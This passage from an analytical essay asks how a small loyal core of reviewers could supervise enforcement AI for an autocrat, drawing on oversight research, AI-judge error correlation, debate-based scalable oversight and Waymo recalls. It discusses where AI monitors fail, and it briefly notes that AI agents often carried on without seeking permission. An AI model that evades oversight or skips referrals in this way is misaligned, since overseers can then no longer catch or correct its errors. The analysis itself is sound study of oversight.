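Other trials found that planted cases mostly make people readier to raise an alarm. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload per reader equal. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. The single readers probably found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with a target from clear ones. They also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds for the paired readers. A ruler might accept more false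 alarms and slower checks for grave decisions, since an unnecessary second look at an order to arrest a general does little harm compared with a wrong arrest.

A second reader doubles the work and often adds less than expected, because both readers tend to miss the same things. Majority voting can even increase misses, because the vote misses any target that most voters miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When a tenth of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them, and majority votes of up to seven students missed still more. A rule that lets either of two reviewers stop an arrest avoids this problem, though it also stops more correct arrests.

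Epping and colleagues got much better results by asking for probabilities and correcting the group's average. In a contest on a medical labelling platform, a fifth of the images to be labelled showed a cancerous cell, and a simple vote of nine people missed 28 percent of them. Other participants estimated how likely each image was to show a cancerous cell. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates using test images with known answers, then averaged nine estimates per image. These averages were systematically too low and missed more than half of the cancerous cells. The researchers then used the test images to correct the averages too, which cut the misses to about 9 percent, with about 3 percent false alarms. But the method required nine judgements per image, and test images made up a third of everyone's work, so a core could use it for a few grave cases at most.

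Letting reviewers see the evidence before the machine's verdict reduces automation bias. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites studies in which computer marks on medical scans did more harm when they were visible from the start than when they appeared after the clinician's first decision. But this method takes longer, because reviewers who must decide before seeing the AI's decision do much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Even with an AI-written draft to start from, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each medical note in the simulations that *For the record* reviews, more than 13 times the 20 seconds reported for Lavender.

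Holding people accountable for accuracy helps them catch an AI's errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested people whose AI gave them wrong answers. They stopped saying "I don't know", were wrong more often and felt more confident. When they were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of effort. The paper also cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that this kind of accountability reduced automation bias. Watching reviewers may help less with rare errors. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not change the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare.

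### Loyalists as reviewers

No study has tested an autocrat's loyal staff as reviewers of an AI's decisions, so any comparison with ordinary reviewers is inference. Loyalists should know the ruler's wishes better. Someone who has worked beside the ruler for 20 years may know that a student is a general's daughter, or that the ruler has quietly forgiven an editor. Loyalists may also try harder than paid testers.

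Trying harder helps people catch errors only up to a point. Radiologists and airport screeners presumably want to find tumours and weapons, yet the low-prevalence effect applies to them too. Loyalists may also lack expertise, since a ruler who selects for loyalty has fewer competent people to choose from. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists resisted wrong advice less than half as often as very experienced ones.

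Fear probably makes loyalists worse at noticing wrong arrests than other mistakes. A reviewer who approves a wrong arrest can put part of the blame on the AI, but one who overrules the AI and frees a man who later organizes a protest takes all the blame, and more of it if the ruler has praised the system in public. The orders given to officials in Xinjiang created similar pressure to approve arrests.

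Holding reviewers accountable improved their accuracy in experiments where somebody knew the right answer. A secret police force seldom does, so its reviewers may be held accountable for disagreeing with the AI instead of for being wrong. Accountability could then backfire. In that case, an evaluator who tested ordinary reviewers on insurance claims would probably overestimate how many wrong arrests a loyal core would stop, but might underestimate how many wrong releases it would catch.

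## Spot checks, AI reviewers and errors that all copies share

Correcting mistakes one at a time is slow, and reviewers miss many of them. But if thousands of copies of an AI make the same mistake for the same reason, the core only has to notice it a few times before it can change the AI's instructions and prevent most of the rest. A small core can therefore achieve more than the review gain suggests, though any shared flaw it overlooks will remain in every copy.

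### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose the core picks 3,000 of the AI's decisions at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of a sample with no mistakes would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The core can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* cases with no mistakes is about 3/*n*. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a core needs about the same size sample for a country as for a city.

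The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every mistake. If they catch 80 percent, the limit rises to 0.125 percent. If they catch only 14 percent, as the testers of Claude Code did, it rises to about 0.7 percent.

Random spot checks catch common faults quickly but are likely to miss rare ones. A fault that affects one decision in 100 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 random cases. But if the AI makes a million decisions in a day and one of them is a disastrous order to arrest a popular general, 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

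Sampling also can't reveal a fault that nothing has triggered yet. An AI might handle small protests well every week and fail at the first one with 200,000 people, and the core could not learn this from any number of files from quiet weeks. The core can check serious decisions more often and invent test cases, but only for dangers it has thought of.

### From a few mistakes to a changed AI

Randomly checking 5 percent of decisions gave a review gain of only 1.05, but that figure includes only the mistakes that reviewers corrected themselves. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions a day, and 4,000 of them come from confusing people who have the same name. If the core reviews a single random sample of 3,000 decisions, the sample would contain about 30 mistakes, 12 of them mistaken identities. Reviewers who catch 80 percent would see about ten of those, enough to notice a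 pattern. If the core then tells the AI to compare birth dates, and this prevents 90 percent of the mistaken identities, the AI makes 3,600 fewer mistakes every day and its error rate falls from 1 to 0.64 percent.

In this correction loop, reviewers find a pattern of errors and engineers work out the cause. The engineers then change the AI's written instructions, or retrain the model if instructions aren't enough. They run the new version on old cases with known outcomes, try it on a few copies, and then install it on the rest.

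The tests matter because a correction can cause new mistakes. If the birth-date rule led the AI to mishandle 0.2 percent of the cases it used to get right, it would add 1,980 mistakes a day and cancel more than half of the improvement. By the rule of three, the engineers need 3,000 test cases with no new mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the new version spoils fewer than 0.1 percent of decisions.

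Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, documented one example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The first known incident happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release to fix it. After testing, Waymo sent the fix to all 3,067 affected cars in stages between November 5 and 17.

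The fix reached the last car eight weeks after the first known incident, but it may not have worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed. Most of the cars' school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

Correcting a human workforce is slower. A ruler who wanted 1,000 officials to compare birth dates would have to train all of them, and some would forget or do it carelessly. Officials who disliked a new rule could also delay applying it, whereas an obedient AI would apply it as soon as it was installed. But officials can protect a ruler from a foolish order, because one of them may ask whether the ruler really meant it. The school-bus error itself was introduced by an update, and none of the cars flagged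 the new behaviour as odd.

### When every copy has the same flaw

If 1,000 officials each had an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging the same case, about ten would get it wrong, and almost never more than 20. A thousand copies of one AI would probably all get it right or nearly all get it wrong. The contrast is less sharp in practice because officials share prejudices and receive the same bad orders, as in Xinjiang. Copies of an AI also handle different cases, so a flaw affects only the copies that encounter its trigger.

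Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 illustrates this. Another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the early incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and traced the problem to the software, which sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The company estimated that all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect. All of them had new software by June 29.

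The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's regulator singled out two events, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101. A day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every US market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban didn't apply. It also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

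Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, and Waymo reports an injury crash rate 82 percent below that of human drivers. So a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have to stop everywhere at once. A taxi company can suspend a human driver who strays into a closed lane, but if a driverless car does so because of a flaw the whole fleet shares, any of the other cars might do the same.

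Random checks would probably have missed the autumn incidents. There were eleven in 40 days in a fleet of 4,488 cars, or about one for every 16,000 days of driving if every car drove every day. A core that checked 3,000 of those days at random would have had about a one in six chance of finding any. People noticed the incidents anyway because road workers and police can see a car in a closed lane, and anyone nearby can film it. A wrong entry in a police file is much harder to notice.

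Waymo could also pause without stranding its passengers, who could still travel by ordinary streets. A ruler who suspended an AI that ordered arrests would need someone else to do its work. Keeping thousands of trained officials in reserve would preserve much of the dependence on people that the AI was supposed to remove. Without them, the ruler would have to choose between using an AI with a known flaw and having no enforcement in the affected area.

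### AI reviewers

A ruler could put AI reviewers between the AI workers and the core to check every decision and pass suspicious ones to a person. This could raise *s*, the share of errors that are referred, even if the AI workers are poor at noticing their own mistakes.

How much AI reviewers help depends on whether they miss the same mistakes. Suppose the AI workers make 10,000 mistakes a day, each reviewer misses 10 percent of them, and a case goes to the core if any reviewer objects. The middle column of the table assumes that the reviewers miss mistakes independently. The last column assumes that each reviewer still misses 10 percent, but that half of those are mistakes every reviewer misses.

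| AI reviewers | Mistakes missed if independent | Mistakes missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 100 | 526 |
| Three | 10 | 501 |

If the core corrected every mistake it was shown, three independent reviewers would give a review gain of 1,000. With the shared blind spot, the gain could never exceed 20, however many reviewers the ruler added. If the core caught only 80 percent of the mistakes it was shown, the gain would be limited to about 5 with independent reviewers and 4.2 with the shared blind spot. A ruler might then be tempted to let the AI reviewers block decisions themselves, which would remove the human limit and make the blind spot the main limit.

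False alarms also add up. If each reviewer independently objected to 1 percent of correct decisions, three reviewers would send the core more than 29,000 correct decisions a day.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

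The pattern persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This implies that when one was wrong, another was also wrong in roughly 60 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent. If the same held for an AI reviewer checking an AI worker, the reviewer would miss about 6,000 of the 10,000 daily mistakes, not 800. That is probably too pessimistic for a reviewer with extra information or instructions to look for faults, but the 5 percent blind spot in the table looks optimistic.

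Researchers express this as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, then

*effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56, so their three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

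People share errors too, though apparently fewer. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the effective number was 4.0 to 5.8 for people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

Running the same model again adds almost nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated judgements by one model were nearly identical. Using different models helps more, especially if they work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models using patterns in their writing. The excess of shared failures over chance was about half as large for the most dissimilar pairs as for the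 most similar pairs, but still above zero.

AI reviewers that make different errors from the leading models are often less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of five small open models were barely correlated with those of the leading models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding them to six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

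A core might catch more errors by reviewing the models' disagreements than by taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 percent. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. If a person reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, then on all but 1.6 percent of the questions, either the models would all be right or the person would have a correct answer to choose from. That person would have a lot to read, and would still have to work out which answer was right.

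### Favouring their own kind

AI reviewers may also be biased towards work that resembles their own. Kim and colleagues describe one way this happens. When a model marks other models' answers against its own, it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so an older model checking a newer one could overturn many good decisions.

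In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the answers themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge images and text, found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family of models.

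*UDA* (2025) measured self-preference ranging from −38 to +90 percent, so some models underrated their own answers. Some apparent favouritism may be deserved, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons mix bias with real differences in quality. An evaluator would need cases with known answers to tell the two apart. A ruler who bought both workers and reviewers from one developer, perhaps because only one was willing to sell, would have particular reason to worry.

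### Judging work the core doesn't understand

AI reviewers can point the core to a suspicious case, but someone in the core still has to judge it. That is easy when two people have the same name but different birth dates, and much harder when an AI recommends freezing 40 bank accounts because of a pattern in two million transfers, or rewrites the software that sorts the files.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem in AI research and explains why people may find an AI's errors harder to spot than a colleague's. AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Training on human ratings also rewards work that looks correct to people, whether or not it is. If the raters consistently made the same mistake, the AI learns it, and later reviewers are likely to make it too.

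Research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge work beyond their own ability. The best-known method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. To judge the frozen accounts, a member of the core would read one AI's case for freezing them and another's case against. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's errors, so the person has to follow only the points in dispute.

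In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent, which still left them wrong on more than four questions in ten. Their gain on related topics was smaller and could easily have been chance. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly gained much less than the humans, and some became less accurate. This counts against replacing human judges with a weaker AI judge.

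Advice from a single AI can make people's judgments less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views, AI debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 percent, while a single AI arguing for one answer lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. When the single AI argued against their existing beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which stronger AI advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

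Oversight may become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger, though debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the AI.

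Debate also can't expose an error that both AIs share, because neither will raise it. And the core would seldom learn which side had been right, so it couldn't tell whether debates were making it more accurate or only more confident.

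## How many AI decisions one loyal supervisor can handle

Spot checks, AI reviewers and debates all leave a person with something to read, and reading takes time. The number of reviewers a ruler needs at work each day is

*reviewers = referrals per day × minutes per referral / working minutes per reviewer*

In the million-decision example, the AI refers 18,000 cases a day. If each takes six minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours a day, the core needs 18,000 × 6/360, or 300, reviewers at work every day of the year. If reviewers work five days a week, the core needs 420 people, or about 475 if each is also away for six weeks a year. Each reviewer at work is responsible for about 3,300 AI decisions a day and reads 60 of them.

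The result depends as much on the minutes as on the number of referrals:

| Time per referral | Reviewers at work each day |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds, as reported for Lavender | 17 |
| 4.5 minutes, as for clinicians editing AI-written notes | 225 |
| 6 minutes | 300 |
| 30 minutes | 1,500 |
| 2 hours | 6,000 |

A ruler can make the core almost any size by changing how long reviewers spend on each file. An outsider who learns that 17 people supervise a million decisions a day can't tell from those numbers whether the AI is excellent or the review is a formality.

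### Managing by exception

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled a firm whose workers handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest to an expert. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, had described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, set out the model and add AI to it. Each request takes up some of the expert's time, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. The firm hires workers until their requests fill the expert's day, which gives

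*span of control = 1/(referral rate × relative time per referral)*

The relative time is the time the expert spends on a referral divided by the time a worker spends on a task. If a referral takes half as long as the original task and workers refer 1 percent of their tasks, one expert can support 200 workers. If they refer 0.1 percent, one expert can support 2,000.

The formula counts workers, which can mislead when the workers are fast, so decisions per supervisor is a better measure than AIs per supervisor. Suppose an official takes an hour per file and a reviewer takes half an hour per referral. If officials refer 1 percent of their files, one reviewer can support 200 of them. An AI that takes one minute per file and refers the same share sends referrals 60 times as often, so the reviewer can support only three or four copies, which together do the work of the 200 officials. Ide and Talamàs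 cite an estimate that current AI works 10 to 100 times faster than people.

More supervisors can make up for a less reliable AI. In the million-decision example, a reviewer reads 60 files a day, half of which contain real errors, and corrects 24 by catching 80 percent of those errors. Each additional reviewer therefore lets the AI make 24 more mistakes a day without increasing the number that remain. If the ruler tolerates 2,800 remaining mistakes a day, an AI working alone can have an error rate of 0.28 percent. With 100 reviewers it can have 0.52 percent, and with 300 it can have 1 percent. A ruler who trusts only 100 people therefore needs an AI with about half the error rate that a ruler who trusts 300 could accept.

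This calculation assumes that the AI keeps referring its mistakes to the supervisor. The workers in Garicano's model ask for help whenever they can't solve a problem, but AI agents in recent tests often carried on without asking. A referral rate of 0.1 percent may mean that an AI rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely notices them, and the formula gives a span of 2,000 either way.

In Ide and Talamàs's version, firms can use AI agents as workers or as experts, and all the agents have the same knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. If the AI knows about as much as the human workers did, the most knowledgeable people switch to supervising it. This arrangement resembles hybrid enforcement. If the AI knows as much as the experts did, it takes over much of the advising, and some experts go back to routine work. No firm in the model puts an expert in charge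 of workers who know more than the expert does.

A ruler who picks the core for loyalty might do that. The ruler could still want the core to watch for disobedience, which the model leaves out, but the core's members would have little to teach the AI about difficult cases. *The Turing Valley* (2024) is less discouraging because it drops the assumption that one party knows more than the other. In its model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, so a person and an AI can each solve problems that the other can't, and together they can solve some that neither could alone. A loyalist who knows which editor the ruler has quietly forgiven could still correct an AI that knows the law and the files far better.

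### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use a very similar formula. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write it as

*fan-out = time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes + 1*

If a drone can fly for ten minutes before it needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 6, because five other drones can fly by themselves while the operator deals with one. Garicano's span is the same calculation without adding the drone being dealt with. If a worker refers one task in 100 to an expert, and each request takes the expert half as long as a task takes the worker, the expert can support 200 workers.

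The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a drone waits because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. If each drone in the example waits two minutes, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. In their simulation, people supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The cut was still 36 percent in a highly automated version where operators handled only exceptions.

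An AI that refers cases explicitly should avoid much of this, because a file in a reviewer's queue is hard to overlook. Mistakes it doesn't refer can still go unnoticed, as the drones did. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Six hours of reading in an eight-hour day is 75 percent, so a core of 300 may already be slightly overworked.

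Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish between how long a robot can work unaided and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, but the operator's judgement also affects the actual number. The researchers found that the usual formulas overestimate fan-out. In a loyal core, a nervous reviewer who keeps opening files the AI didn't refer would oversee fewer decisions than the AI's reliability allows.

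### Swarms, robotaxis and coding agents

In early experiments, one person controlled a small number of vehicles or robots. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that Olsen and Wood's users reached a plateau at about eight simulated robots and gained less and less from additional ones. Olsen and Wood suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task.

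A much larger figure comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at army training sites built to look like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed the swarm, while sensors and a computer model estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload.

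The commander managed this by directing groups of robots instead of individual ones. The team had written and simulated the mission plans beforehand, and the commander could order a group to survey a building and let software choose the robots. This is closer to issuing a standing order than to reviewing 100 decisions. The robots also had an easier job than police, since printed tags that their cameras could read stood in for enemies and bystanders. The study covered only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system.

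The commander also needed other people to change the drones' batteries and to walk through the launch area with a device that revived drones the exercise had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. A claim that one loyalist can control 100 machines should include the number of other people needed to keep them running.

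Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, or one employee for about every ten cars. The assistants respond when a car requests help with an unclear situation rather than watching continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice.

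This resembles a core handling referrals, but we can't tell from the ratio how often the cars request help. The fleet was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per hour for each assistant on duty. If a request took one minute, the cars would be requesting help on most rides if assistants were busy half the time, but only about once in 57 rides if assistants were busy 1 percent of the time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies his staff asked refused to say how often people intervene. Anyone assessing a hybrid enforcement system would face the same problem if the government published the size of the core but not the number of referrals.

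The Senate report also describes a case in which the human made things worse. A remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject such advice, but this one relied on it.

Expansion can keep the referral rate up even as the AI improves. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and that they kept running into situations they weren't prepared for. An enforcement AI that moved from parking fines to tax fraud, or from one province to the next, would probably keep running into unfamiliar cases too.

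The same limit applies to programmers who run several coding agents at once. Suppose each agent works for two minutes between requests for permission, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The programmer could run seven agents but would have no time for anything else. The easy way to run 20 is to let them act without asking, as many of the users with hundreds of requests per session had done. Those users could run more agents because they had stopped reviewing the work, which may have been no better than before.

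### The calibration dilemma

Searching a whole population for hidden opponents creates far more work per real case than the earlier examples, in which the AI already had the cases in front of it. The system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the state acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may provoke a backlash, while raising it leaves more opponents free to organize.

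In one example, a system scans a million people for ten real threats and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At six minutes each, the alarms would occupy 167 reviewers for a day. A country of 50 million would need more than 8,000. The ruler wouldn't need that many every day if the system remembered whom the core had already cleared, but new messages and movements would keep raising alarms. Reviewers would also miss some of the real threats, because people overlook rare targets.

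China's zero-covid policy is Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens controls at a sensitive moment and then abruptly loosens them. The health code system used a fixed cut-off and sent some people into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. After the protests of November 2022, Beijing abruptly dropped most of the controls but still detained or pressured some protesters.

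The example shows that rigid automated controls can anger people until a government gives way. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because the codes were meant to track infection and Beijing was also under economic strain. Beijing abandoned a policy, which is a bigger step than adjusting a threshold.

A core's workload can jump when a ruler changes the alarm threshold. If lowering it before a contested election raises alarms from 1,000 to 10,000 per million people, the core suddenly needs ten times as many reviewers.

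Even when opponents are rare, a more accurate AI raises fewer false alarms for each real one. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue instead that better AI can't remove the dilemma. Their first reason is that opponents are so rare that false alarms will always far outnumber real ones, regardless of computing power. The table assumes that the system catches all ten threats in a million people and that each alarm takes six minutes to review.

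| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, two people could check every alarm in a day, so human review would no longer be the bottleneck. The ruler would still have to trade false alarms against missed cases.

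It is unclear whether an AI can reach that rate and still catch the opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian's second reason, that people adapt to surveillance, is stronger here. If an organizer discusses everything in person, the data may contain nothing to distinguish her from her neighbours, in which case a more capable AI wouldn't find her either. The ruler would also have trouble measuring how many opponents the AI misses. With ten threats per million, a country of ten million has only about 100 to test the system on, and the best-hidden ones would be missing from the test.

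Their third reason is that officials distort the data. Local authorities underreport unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. Hybrid enforcement might reduce this problem, because an AI that collected its own data would bypass many of those officials. But companies that sell surveillance systems also overstate the systems' reliability, and a ruler with few independent officials would have fewer ways to discover this.

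The dilemma also depends on the ruler caring about false alarms, and the authorities in Xinjiang seem not to have cared. False alarms did Beijing more harm under zero-covid, perhaps because those controls applied to the whole population, including the majority whose acquiescence it needed.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming a known suspect's identity, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human review. Those tasks would make up much of the work in hybrid enforcement. Their argument therefore counts mostly against a small core that tries to find unknown opponents in a large population, and much less against one that supervises taxes, permits and the pursuit of people already on a list.

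### When everything needs review at once

A core large enough for an average day can still fail on a busy one. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, taking longer over some than others. The average time to clear a case, including the wait, is the average handling time divided by the share of capacity that is spare. If handling takes six minutes on average, clearing a case takes an average of half an hour at 80 percent load and two hours at 95 percent. At 100 percent, the queue grows without limit, so the 300 reviewers calculated earlier are too few even for ordinary days.

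Sharing one queue greatly shortens waits. If 300 interchangeable reviewers were busy 95 percent of the time, about 15 would be free on average, and a typical case would wait only a few seconds. But loyalists may not be interchangeable. If each reviewer handles one district because nobody else knows its people, the core has 300 separate queues, each with the long waits of the simple model. Long waits also occur if only one trusted person can approve the arrest of an army officer. And sharing a queue doesn't help once cases arrive faster than the whole core can read them.

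On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but their requests spiked and created a backlog.

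Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that lights began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for ordinary traffic reasons.

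SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

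Some of the stuck cars were blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that assistants may then have to free certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. Arrests at a protest are linked in a similar way. If the police detain 400 people on one informer's word, a reviewer who reads a single file may not see that all 400 cases depend on the same statement.

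Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request human review. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a system for prioritizing problems. Reducing requests is sensible if the cars were nearly always right when they sent them. For an enforcement AI during an uprising, it would mean less human review of the AI's responses to events it has never seen.

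Suppose unrest triples the AI's mistakes to 30,000 a day and its referrals to 54,000, half of which are real errors. The ruler keeps 375 reviewers, who can read 22,500 files a day at six minutes each and use 80 percent of that capacity on a normal day. The core can leave the remaining files waiting, read everything faster, or let the AI act on whatever nobody has read. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 50 percent for reviewers who skim, instead of 80 percent, because accuracy drops under time pressure.

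| Response | Wrong decisions that take effect each day | Cases left waiting each day |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5,250 | 31,500 |
| Skim, at 2.5 minutes per file | 16,500 | 0 |
| Let the AI decide the rest | 21,000 | 0 |

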